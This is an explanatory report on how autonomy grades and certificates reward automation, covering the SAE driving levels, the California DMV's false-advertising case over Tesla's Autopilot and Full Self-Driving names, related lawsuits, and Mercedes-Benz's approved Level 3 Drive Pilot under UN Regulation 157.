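# Grades and certificates that reward AI autonomy, and their effect on safety

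## Autonomy levels, certificates and how a grade earns money

An autonomy level is a numbered class based on how much of a task a system does without a person. The best-known scale, for driving, dates from 2014 and runs from 0 to 5. China added grades for AI phones, computers and other devices in 2026. The driving levels began as a shared vocabulary for engineers and lawyers, but a high grade can also earn a company money. A government may subsidise products with a high grade or favour them in its own purchasing, a regulator may reserve some kinds of business for them, and a company can advertise the grade. The maker then earns more when its product relies less on people, whether or not the product is ready to.

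In December 2026, Mercedes-Benz is opening early access to MB.Drive Assist Pro in selected Californian cities. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes it as a point-to-point driver-assistance system, meaning it can help with a whole journey, not only a stretch of motorway. It is a Level 2 system, which means it steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise at all times. If the engineers used the same sensors and computers to build a feature for slow motorway traffic, and the company told drivers they could read until the car prompted them to take over, that feature would be Level 3. At Level 3, the system drives within set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when prompted.

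The engineering would get harder. With a supervising driver, a maker can cap how sharply the system steers or brakes, so that no fault overwhelms the driver, who is relied on to correct the rest. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a paper on safety engineering, treats such caps as an effective and simple protection at Levels 0 to 2. They give much less protection when the driver is reading. The sensors and software then have to catch the dangers that the driver used to catch, and the system has to detect when it is nearing its limits and call the driver back in time. In some countries the maker would also need a regulator's permission. In return, it could sell drivers time to do other things. Anyone who rewards the level number alone is rewarding that free time without checking whether the engineering is sound.

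### The SAE driving levels

The numbers come from SAE International, an engineers' association that sets standards for the vehicle industry. It first issued them in January 2014 in document J3016 and now maintains them jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving features by the roles of the person and the system.

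| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Nothing to take over from |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 2, partial | System does both | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3, conditional | System, within set conditions | System | The person in the car, when asked |
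| 4, high | System, within set conditions | System | System, by reaching a safe stop |
| 5, full | System, wherever a typical driver could drive | System | System, by reaching a safe stop |

The driver must watch the road at Level 2, but the system takes this over at Level 3. The Level 3 driver must still respond to the car's requests and to obvious faults that the system may not be monitoring, such as a broken suspension. At Level 4, someone in the driver's seat may sleep while the system drives within set conditions, because it can reach a safe stop without a person's help. For instance, it can pull on to the hard shoulder and switch on the hazard lights.

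The "set conditions", which SAE calls the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and areas in which a feature is meant to work. They matter as much as the level, which doesn't show how wide they are. SAE points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. A company can therefore sometimes get a higher level by narrowing the conditions, without improving the technology.

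Use of J3016 is voluntary. The standard "imposes no requirements", in SAE's words, and its levels have legal force only where a legislature or agency gives it to them. A feature that misses Level 4 because a remote person sometimes has to step in is a Level 3 feature, and SAE warns against calling it "non-compliant" or "unsafe" for that reason. Regulators and lawmakers have borrowed the vocabulary. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the SAE definitions, and Germany has written separate laws for cars at Level 3 and at Level 4.

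SAE also calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they name different divisions of labour and do not rank them from worse to better. It rules out fractions such as 2.5 and qualified labels such as "partial Level 4", because these blur who is responsible for what. The industry term "Level 2+" and subsidies that rise with the level number still treat the scale as a ranking.

SAE holds that nobody can write a complete set of tests that would establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. A Level 3 feature stays at Level 3 if the driver falls asleep, and a prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver watches the road and steps in. This is sensible for a vocabulary, since a feature should not change level every time it fails. But it is a poor basis for a reward, because a body that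 pays by SAE level and adds no tests of its own is paying for what the manufacturer says it intended the feature to do.

SAE has not revised J3016 in 2025 or 2026, so the April 2021 edition is still current. ISO and SAE are working on a replacement for ISO's technically equivalent version. They opened the project in August 2023 under the title *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, and the iTeh Standards catalogue lists the 2021 text as due for revision.

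### Claims, tests, ratings and approvals

If the maker itself states the level, a buyer or a ministry will want to know who has checked the product. The word "certified" is little help, because people use it for at least four different arrangements.

The weakest form of certification is the maker's own claim. American car law relies heavily on it. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no agency approves a model before it goes on sale. Such claims can still be useful when the criteria are public. In *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Mueller describes how 20 carmakers pledged to fit automatic emergency braking that met published minimums. By the 2023 deadline, all 20 said they had it on at least 95% of their lighter vehicles. However, the carmakers weren't paid according to a grade, and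 the feature they promised was itself a safety feature.

Strictly speaking, a certificate is a statement by someone other than the maker that a product passed a stated test. When testing is voluntary, as with the UL safety mark on many American household appliances, the maker chooses which products to send to a laboratory and usually pays for the work. A missing mark is hard to interpret, because the maker may not have submitted the product or may have kept quiet about a failure.

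In a consumer rating, the rater picks the products and publishes both good and bad results. IIHS, which American insurers fund, has rated the safeguards in Level 2 systems since 2024. A safeguard is a feature that keeps a person attentive or lets them see, confirm, stop or undo what the system does. The ratings cover driver monitoring, alerts that grow more insistent, and what the car does when the driver fails to respond. No law requires a carmaker to score well. The rating is unusual in that a car gains nothing for doing more of the driving.

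Type approval is a government decision that a vehicle model meets the rules and may be sold. It is the only one of these arrangements that can keep a product off the market, but Germany's example suggests that it may not settle whether a vehicle is safe. Germany passed its Level 3 law in 2017 and its Level 4 law in 2021. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) credits the country with being the first to regulate the approval of automated vehicles for its home market. The same paper finds no clear definition of "safety" or "risk" in either the German road traffic act or the regulation that implements the approvals. Read literally, several paragraphs require operation free of hazards, which no vehicle can achieve. An annex sets a different standard by asking for test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

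China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems received formal approval in June 2026.

### Four ways a grade earns money

The most direct reward is a graded subsidy, a public payment that rises with the grade on a product's label. China's 2024 appliance trade-in programme, for example, paid 15% of the price of goods in the second energy-efficiency class and 20% for those in the first.

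Under a purchasing preference, a government favors products with a certain grade when it buys for itself. The US Energy Policy Act of 2005 required federal agencies to buy products with the Energy Star efficiency label or an equivalent federal designation, so makers whose products missed the grade could lose federal sales.

Permission to sell or charge can be worth more than either. Some American states let a company run vehicles with no licensed driver on board, and Mueller notes that these states generally require the vehicle to be able to stop safely by itself. That ability separates Level 4 from Level 3, and it can save a taxi company from having to pay a driver on every trip.

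An autonomy grade can help sell a product without any public body being involved. In the 2024 model year, Mercedes-Benz could advertise itself as the first company to offer Level 3 driving to American consumers, while Tesla sold a Level 2 system under the name Full Self-Driving.

The amount of checking behind these rewards varies. A regulator that grants permission can ask for evidence first and withdraw the permission later. A maker that advertises its product earns money as soon as customers believe the advertisement. The rules for subsidies and purchasing preferences may require an outside test or accept the maker's word, and the test may measure safety or only what the product can do unaided. Subsidies and preferences also tend to depend on thresholds, so a maker whose product is just below one has a strong reason to reach it and much less reason to spend on improvements that don't change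 the grade.

### Autonomy and safety as separate measurements

This matters largely because a higher level does not reliably mean a safer product. The level describes who does the work, while a safety result measures how often things go wrong, for instance in crashes per million miles. That result depends on the roads, the quality of the system and what the person does. Either the level or the safety result can change without the other.

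SAE leaves automatic emergency braking off its scale, for example, because the system steps in for a moment and does not drive on a sustained basis. A car with excellent emergency braking but no other driver assistance is therefore at Level 0. Yet Mueller cites an IIHS study in which forward collision warning combined with automatic braking halved rear-end crashes. A payment tied to the SAE level would give a maker nothing for fitting emergency braking.

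Moving from there to Level 2 has not brought a clear further gain. IIHS (2024) reported two studies of BMW, Mini and Nissan cars, one using insurance claims and the other police records. In the insurance data, Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no additional benefit. For BMW and Mini cars, too, Level 2 brought no statistically significant improvement over lower-level features.

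Jessica Cicchino, a senior researcher at IIHS, used police records from 17 states to compare crash rates from 2013 to 2022. Rogues with warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those that also had ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. But the extra reduction was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little use for the system, and the differences were greatest in the dark. The cars with ProPILOT Assist were also more likely to have good headlights, which lower trims lacked. Better headlights, or differences between the buyers, most likely account for some or all of the extra reduction.

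The cars in these studies were between five and eleven years old by 2024, and newer systems may do better. Neither data set showed whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. The studies do not prove that Level 2 is useless for safety, but they show how easily a higher level can be credited with the effect of other equipment that comes in the same package. A subsidy office comparing crash rates by grade could make the same mistake.

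By contrast, Mueller reports that Waymo's driverless taxis, which are Level 4, had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities and years. That is a strong result for one company's service, but it comes from counting crashes and miles, and another firm's car could be classed as Level 4 without any such record. Mueller thinks safety at the higher levels "is not a guarantee" and will depend on whether companies design their vehicles to avoid crashes or to please customers, for example by exceeding the speed limit.

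So a reward for autonomy may sometimes improve safety, but it may also lead a company to deploy before its safeguards are ready. Judging a particular scheme requires knowing whether the reward changed what companies launched or when, and how those changes affected safety. If the effect was bad, the next question is whether the payer could tie the money to a safety result without losing the benefits automation can bring.

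## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving names in California

Tesla began using the name Autopilot for driver assistance in 2014 and the name Full Self-Driving in 2016. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes on highways, while Full Self-Driving also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals on city streets. Both are Level 2 systems on the SAE scale, but even a buyer who has never heard of the scale could take "Full Self-Driving" to mean full automation, its highest level. Tesla had in effect graded its own cars, and no outside body had tested whether they met that grade.

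California requires companies to get a permit before putting cars at Level 3 or above on public roads, but Level 2 cars don't need one. Tesla could therefore avoid the permit requirement by describing its software to the state as driver assistance, while describing it to customers as self-driving. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, from an electric vehicle news site that is often scathing about Tesla, reports that the state found the company was telling the public one thing and the regulator another. Electrek (2024) put the price of Full Self-Driving at $8,000 and noted that some owners had paid up to $15,000.

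### What Tesla advertised

The regulator in this case is California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state. In 2018, two consumer groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, wrote to the DMV asking it to act on the Autopilot name (Center for Auto Safety, 2018). They pointed out that the feature was only Level 2, and said that some customers who thought it safer than it was had died or been injured. The DMV opened its investigation in May 2021.

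Formal charges followed in July 2022. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) concerns Tesla's licence to sell cars, and a parallel case concerned its licence to make them. The department cited Tesla's marketing, mainly its website, from five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. It objected to the two names and to a statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". It also objected to a longer passage describing a journey in which the owner would get in and name a destination, or say nothing and let the car find one in the owner's calendar. On arrival, the owner would get out at the entrance and the car would park itself. That would be at least Level 4 on the SAE scale, because nobody is left in the car to take over.

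Tesla had also published a disclaimer that the features then available needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The department considered that the disclaimer contradicted the names and so could not make up for them. Anyone who relies on a grade to inform buyers has the same problem, because buyers see the name repeatedly in advertisements and news stories but may read the qualification only once, if at all.

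The department made a further filing in November 2023, and its later press releases date the accusations to that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported that Tesla by then risked losing its manufacturing licence and having to repay customers.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla responded that it had repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car. It also pointed to the word "capability" in the full product name, Full Self-Driving Capability. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), its lawyers argued that the phrase meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they already could. Tesla defended the name Autopilot by comparing it to an aircraft's autopilot, which does most of the flying while a pilot stays in charge.

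Tesla also blamed the department for waiting. The company had used both names openly for years while the department knew and said nothing, and it claimed to have relied on that silence as implicit approval. The department did delay, and the 2018 letter makes the delay harder to excuse. But buyers can't learn what a car can do from a regulator's silence, and an inaccurate name remains inaccurate even if the regulator doesn't object. The delay did let Tesla keep selling under those names.

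Finally, Tesla invoked the US Constitution's protection of free speech, arguing that California's advertising rules restricted speech that was "truthful and nonmisleading". American law protects truthful advertising much more strongly than misleading advertising, so this defence could succeed only if the names did not mislead. In June 2024 Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge in the case, refused to dismiss it before hearing evidence. An administrative law judge hears a state agency's case against a licence holder and proposes a decision, which the agency may adopt or change.

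### The judge's reasoning on each name

Cox held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision that November. She treated the two names differently.

The judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading, though not plainly false, because a reasonable person could wrongly believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant attention. In a passage that Electrek quotes, she placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping some room to deny it. The aircraft comparison therefore did not help Tesla. It showed that the word has an innocent meaning, but the judge objected that it also has a misleading one, from which Tesla benefited.

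Cox was blunter about the name "Full Self-Driving Capability", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". A reasonable consumer would probably think that such a car could travel safely without a driver's undivided attention, a belief she rejected "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter", according to the Daily Dot. Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, but also that the name was a promise about future software. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because buyers would have reason to pay for the promise only if they took it seriously. Cox also rejected the claim that Tesla had only been describing its intentions. The sentence about trips with no action from the driver was in the present tense, and other text on the website suggested that only legal obstacles prevented full autonomy.

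Tesla emphasized that no customer had come forward in the case to complain. Customers had sued over Full Self-Driving elsewhere, but the judge did not need their complaints to rule. TechCrunch's *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* quotes her as holding that the department may act to prevent deceptive advertising without evidence that any particular advertisement deceived or harmed anyone. In principle, this lets the department act quickly. It also meant the ruling did not determine how many buyers Tesla had misled, or whether any of them crashed as a result.

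Cox decided against making Tesla repay customers because the case had not established an amount of financial harm and calculating one would have been impractical. She instead proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. Tesla called that "draconian". Cox replied that without the threat of suspension, the department had no reason to expect Tesla to change the Autopilot name.

### The reduced penalty and the name change

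The department adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department put the suspension of the manufacturing licence permanently on hold. This removed the threat to Tesla's factory in Fremont, which builds around half a million cars a year. The 30-day suspension of the sales licence remained, but Tesla had 60 days to avoid it.

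The order now concerned only "Autopilot". Steve Gordon, the department's director, explained in Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) that Tesla had replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" during the proceedings. Tesla therefore kept the words "Full Self-Driving", although the judge had found the original name unambiguously false, but had to give up "Autopilot", which she had found only ambiguous.

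Under the terms described in The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now*, Tesla was in breach as long as it used "Autopilot" for features that did not operate at SAE Level 3, 4 or 5. It could file a statement that it had stopped doing so, or one that it had changed the software so that the cars reached one of those levels, with enough detail for the department to evaluate. The department would reply within 15 days. The department put the suspension on hold for 90 days, which left time for the filing and the reply.

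Changing the software would have let Tesla keep a valuable name by raising the autonomy level, and the order did not require a safety result. A Level 3 car would have needed a separate state permit, so Tesla could not simply have declared the change. Even so, a company trying to save its brand would have had two months to launch a system that lets drivers look away, so it is fortunate that dropping the word was much easier.

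The California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and the company's sales were not interrupted.

Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reports that Tesla had already asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to set aside the order, which it called "deeply flawed". The complaint is dated 13 February, a day before the compliance deadline. Tesla argues that the department never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars could drive safely without a human, and it repeats its argument about the department's long silence. There is no public sign of a ruling yet. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* suggests that Tesla is fighting an order it has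 already obeyed because a formal finding of false advertising is useful to people suing it over crashes and awkward for a company whose share price depends heavily on robotaxis.

### Subscriptions and the chief executive's pay

The way Tesla complied also changed what it sells. In January 2026 it discontinued Autopilot, which had come with the car, in the United States and Canada. This gave drivers who wanted the car to steer for them a stronger reason to pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In February Tesla stopped selling that package for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only as a subscription at $99 a month. At that rate, a subscriber would take almost seven years to pay $8,000.

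Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* notes that one-time sales ended on the date of the department's deadline, and treats this as no coincidence. The timing suggests a link, but Tesla also had commercial reasons to prefer a subscription. A subscription lowers the entry price and brings in money every month. A customer who pays for this month's software also has less of a legal claim to a car that will drive itself one day. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that the price will rise as the software improves.

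Musk has a personal stake in the number of subscribers. The pay plan that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025 offers him up to about 424 million shares in twelve equal blocks. To earn each block, he must bring Tesla's market value past a threshold, the lowest being $2 trillion, and meet one of twelve operating goals, none of which is a safety result. One goal is ten million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions. The others are 20 million vehicles delivered, a million robotaxis in commercial service, a million humanoid robots delivered and eight profit targets.

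The plan defines Full Self-Driving as any advanced driving system that offers autonomous "or similar" functions under specified conditions, whatever its SAE level or marketing name, so subscriptions to a supervised Level 2 system appear to count. Tesla claims 1.1 million subscribers so far, including people who bought the package outright. To reach ten million, it must persuade far more drivers that the software is worth paying for every month. Better and safer software would help, but so would a name that leads people to overestimate what the software can do.

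### What drivers infer from a name

Whether such names mislead people is partly an empirical question, and Tesla was among the first to collect data on it. In 2016, after German regulators had called "Autopilot" misleading, Tesla commissioned an online survey of its owners in Germany. *Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016) reports the company's result that 98% of respondents understood what the system could and could not do.

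In 2019, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, identifying each by name without the carmaker. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, about twice the share for the other systems. Since respondents had little information besides the name, this is good evidence that "Autopilot" suggested more autonomy than names such as ProPILOT Assist.

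In 2022 IIHS published a survey of about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. It found that 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise had the highest figure even though its name doesn't refer to autonomy. It lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads, which may have influenced their views more than the name did. The groups also bought different cars for different reasons, so the gaps can't be attributed to the names alone.

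The newest evidence comes from the California hearing, where the judge considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing, including one of Tesla's own. According to Electrek, Tesla's polling expert found that the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Electrek is hostile to Tesla and doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions. Even so, the figure is striking because Tesla had an interest in a low one.

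The figures of a third of buyers and 2% of owners do not necessarily conflict, because owners have experienced the car's warnings and seen it make mistakes. Some Tesla drivers at charging stations in San Jose told reporters for KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing* that they had never thought the car could drive itself. But the name helps sell the car before buyers have any experience with it, so shoppers' understanding is the better test of whether the name earned Tesla money that an accurate one would not have.

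These surveys recorded what people believed or said they were comfortable doing, but none measured crashes. A driver who knows the rules may still look at a phone after an uneventful hour on the motorway, and one who misunderstands the name may pay attention because of the car's alerts. To isolate the effect of a name, researchers would need crash rates for the same software sold to similar drivers under two names. Tesla's changes in 2026 don't offer that comparison, because the company withdrew the Autopilot product along with the name.

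Official crash figures also do not show whether the names affect safety. In October 2025 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas after linking 58 incidents to Full Self-Driving, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. These driving errors would be dangerous whatever the system was called, although a driver who trusts the car too much is less likely to catch them.

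### The class action

The California order did not give past customers refunds. Some of them were already suing Tesla in federal court to recover money. Their case is based on a claim on Tesla's website that cars built since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The buyers say the claim was false and persuaded them to pay extra for software that does not work as promised.

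In 2025 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, allowed thousands of buyers to sue together as a class, reasoning that they had probably been exposed to the hardware statement on the website. On 16 October 2026 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed her decision. A class action works only if the court can answer the main questions for everyone at once. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the panel found that the buyers could not show that every class member had seen the statement, so a court would have to ask what each person read before paying.

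The panel did not decide whether the statement was false, and the lawsuit continues. The buyers' lawyers said the judges had not fully appreciated how important the statement was to Tesla's marketing. According to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*, the lawyers have asked the full court to take up the question.

For now, the ruling matters mostly because of the money involved. A buyer who paid $8,000 or even $15,000 will seldom find it worth suing Tesla alone, but thousands of claims together could cost the company more than it gained from the advertising. The decision also rewards companies that spread their marketing over a website, interviews and social media, because this leaves less proof of what any one customer saw than printing the same words on every contract.

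### The Benavides verdict

The largest sum a jury has ordered Tesla to pay over its driver assistance followed a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

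In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The jury held Tesla liable for a defective design and for failing to warn, and the judge had removed a claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial. Electrek therefore goes too far when it treats the verdict as proof that the names misled drivers. The plaintiffs used Tesla's and Musk's public statements to explain why the driver trusted the car, but they also criticized the engineering, including that Autopilot would run on roads it was not designed for. We cannot tell how much of the $243 million, if any, the jury awarded because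 of the name.

The verdict has affected other cases. Electrek counted at least four more Autopilot lawsuits that Tesla settled in the following six months. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that Tesla settled in September 2026 with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S had hit a fire truck in California in 2023. That suit did depend on advertising. The family alleged that he thought the car would drive itself, while Tesla said that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. Judge Vince Chhabria had called the Autopilot name "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to go to a jury. The settlement terms are confidential, so the public and other carmakers can't learn how much Tesla paid.

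### Which remedies changed the reward

The department's order got Tesla to change its wording within two months, after years of argument, because the company stood to lose a month of sales in its biggest American market. But the penalty applied to the use of one word, so Tesla could avoid it by dropping that word and keep everything it had earned. It then steered drivers towards a more expensive product that still has "Self-Driving" in its name. Adding "(Supervised)" did at least make the driver's duty visible to buyers. Regulators elsewhere have gone further on language: Tesla dropped the "Self-Driving" branding in Europe in October 2026, China restricts how carmakers advertise driver assistance, and a British law of 2024 allows the government to reserve certain terms for authorised self-driving vehicles.

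The move to subscriptions changed the reward, though no regulator ordered it. Tesla can no longer collect thousands of dollars in advance for abilities that the car may never have, and a disappointed customer can cancel after a month. This is an improvement, but it makes Tesla's income depend on whether drivers like the product rather than whether they are safe with it. Many people would gladly pay more for a system that gave them fewer alerts.

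Refunds would have been the most direct way to take back what Tesla earned under the old name. Judge Cox declined to order them and the Ninth Circuit has made them harder to win, so Tesla has kept most of that money. Only the crash verdicts have made it pay on a large scale. They have the advantage of depending on what happened on the road, but they are slow and uncertain. The Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict, and the $243 million award is about what 205,000 subscribers pay Tesla in a year.

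## Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot and the market for approved Level 3

Mercedes-Benz built a Level 3 system and sought a regulator's approval before selling it, whereas Tesla chose a name that suggested more automation than its cars had. In December 2021 the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves vehicles in Germany, accepted Drive Pilot, a system for slow motorway traffic. Just over four years later, Mercedes left it out of the new version of its flagship car. BMW, the only other company selling Level 3 cars in Germany, soon did the same. These decisions suggest that a higher approved level is not always profitable.

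### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The German authority applied UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021 and, according to the United Nations, has 57 parties. Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals, but each country's own traffic law still determines whether a driver may look away from the road. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs in April 2026 would require an approving authority to give other affected countries at least 30 days' notice, which may mean that some governments are uneasy about relying on a foreign decision.

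A car may drive itself under the regulation only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows up to 130 km/h but requires the sensors to reach at least 46 metres ahead at 60 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes by itself when it has to stop because the driver has not responded.

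The system can start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the system passes a self-check and the data recorder is working. It must then keep checking that the driver is able to take over, so the driver may read but not sleep. Each check requires at least two separate signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, from the last 30 seconds. If the system cannot find them, it warns the driver, and within 15 seconds it prompts the driver to take over.

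The system must avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some situations, the regulation has a numerical test. Suppose a slower car cuts in at a steady speed, after its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The Level 3 car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, is more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

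where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is equivalent to waiting 0.35 seconds and then braking at 6 m/s². If the difference is 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres of road. A collision may be unavoidable if the other car cuts in closer than that, but the system must not respond by switching itself off.

When the car approaches something it cannot handle, such as its motorway exit or a stretch without lane markings, it alerts the driver to take over with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also stops any film playing on the built-in screen. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. The system keeps driving in the meantime, and unless there is a severe fault, it must give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car.

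This stop is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It may pull on to the hard shoulder if it can change lanes; otherwise it stops in its own lane. It then stays there until someone drives it away. A stationary car in a motorway lane is itself dangerous, so the stop is a backup for when the driver fails to respond, and the system remains at Level 3.

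The data recorder logs when the system goes on or off, each request to take over and its cause, and any emergency manoeuvre, detected collision or severe fault. Each entry includes the time, accurate to within a second, and the software version. These records help investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control. They are less useful for judging how well the system drove, because the regulation does not require the recorder to keep video or the software's reasons for a decision.

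Track tests cover only a small share of what happens on a motorway, so the authority also audits the manufacturer. The manufacturer must submit a hazard analysis and evidence that its system will be no riskier than manual driving. The authority spot-checks both, tests the car on a track and in real traffic, and simulates a fault in at least one component. It also examines how the manufacturer finds and fixes safety problems after cars go on sale. The manufacturer must report critical incidents, including collisions with other road users.

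The authority that approves a model accepts the risk that remains when the model enters service. The manufacturer stays responsible for the system's safety throughout its life. Approval therefore requires far more of a manufacturer than choosing an SAE level does.

### The newer UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for automated driving that are broader than Regulation 157 and cover city streets as well as motorways. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules take two legal forms. One is a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, under which countries would recognise each other's approvals, as they do under Regulation 157. Both distinguish systems that need a person to take over, as Level 3 does, from systems that do not.

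Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and that the manufacturer must keep monitoring it after sale. CTV News reports that the rules do not cover assisted driving, so they exclude Level 2 systems.

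Regulation 185 cannot come into force before the end of January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the parties do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) suggested that the new rules would take effect within about a month, which is wrong for this regulation.

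### Drive Pilot in Germany, Nevada and California

Drive Pilot needed much more equipment than ordinary driver assistance. According to Mercedes-Benz (2021), the S-Class carried lidar, which measures distances with a laser, as well as microphones to detect sirens and a wetness sensor in the wheel well. It also had backup steering, braking and electrical systems. The driver could shop online or watch a film while the car travelled at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic on suitable stretches of Germany's 13,191 km motorway network.

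Nevada came next, in January 2023. Mercedes-Benz's announcement, *Certification for SAE Level 3 system for U.S. market* (2023), described Nevada as the first state to confirm that the system complied with its rules. But The Drive points out that Nevada does not certify individual systems or approve them by SAE level. The manufacturer certifies its own system, including that it can stop safely after a malfunction. The word "certification" was accurate in the American legal sense, but readers could easily think Nevada had tested the car.

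In June 2023, the California DMV (2023) gave Mercedes the permit that Level 3 cars need, making it the first company allowed to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public in the state. According to IoT World Today's *Mercedes’ ‘Hands-off, Eyes-off’ Tech OK’d in California*, the permit limited the system to 40 mph and to certain highways, in daylight and good weather, away from construction zones. Owners had to watch a video about the system before Mercedes would activate it.

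Mercedes has published little about Drive Pilot sales. Fortune (2024) reported that Mercedes had sold one Drive Pilot car in California by April 2024, according to the DMV, and that the company would not confirm any numbers. Sales had started only the previous December, so this is weak evidence about how many Americans would eventually have bought one. The news aggregator Particle.news put the American price of Drive Pilot at about $2,500 a year.

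In December 2024 the German authority approved a faster version of Drive Pilot, for up to 95 km/h. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), the starting price stayed at €5,950 and existing owners would get the update free. The cars needed no new parts. Mercedes advertised Drive Pilot as the fastest certified Level 3 system in a standard production car and said it hoped to reach 130 km/h by the end of the decade. The faster version was available only in Germany. Mercedes told Carscoops that the American limit remained 60 km/h.

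### Who answers for a crash

The press reported in 2022 that Mercedes would accept legal responsibility while Drive Pilot was driving. Under German law, this does not necessarily mean that the company would pay for every crash.

Under the 2017 change to Germany's Road Traffic Act, a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver, and must take over without delay when the car signals them to or when it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended. A driver who ignores the signal is likely to be at fault. Because the law allows drivers to read while the system is on, a driver who was reading has a good defence if the car runs into another vehicle without warning them.

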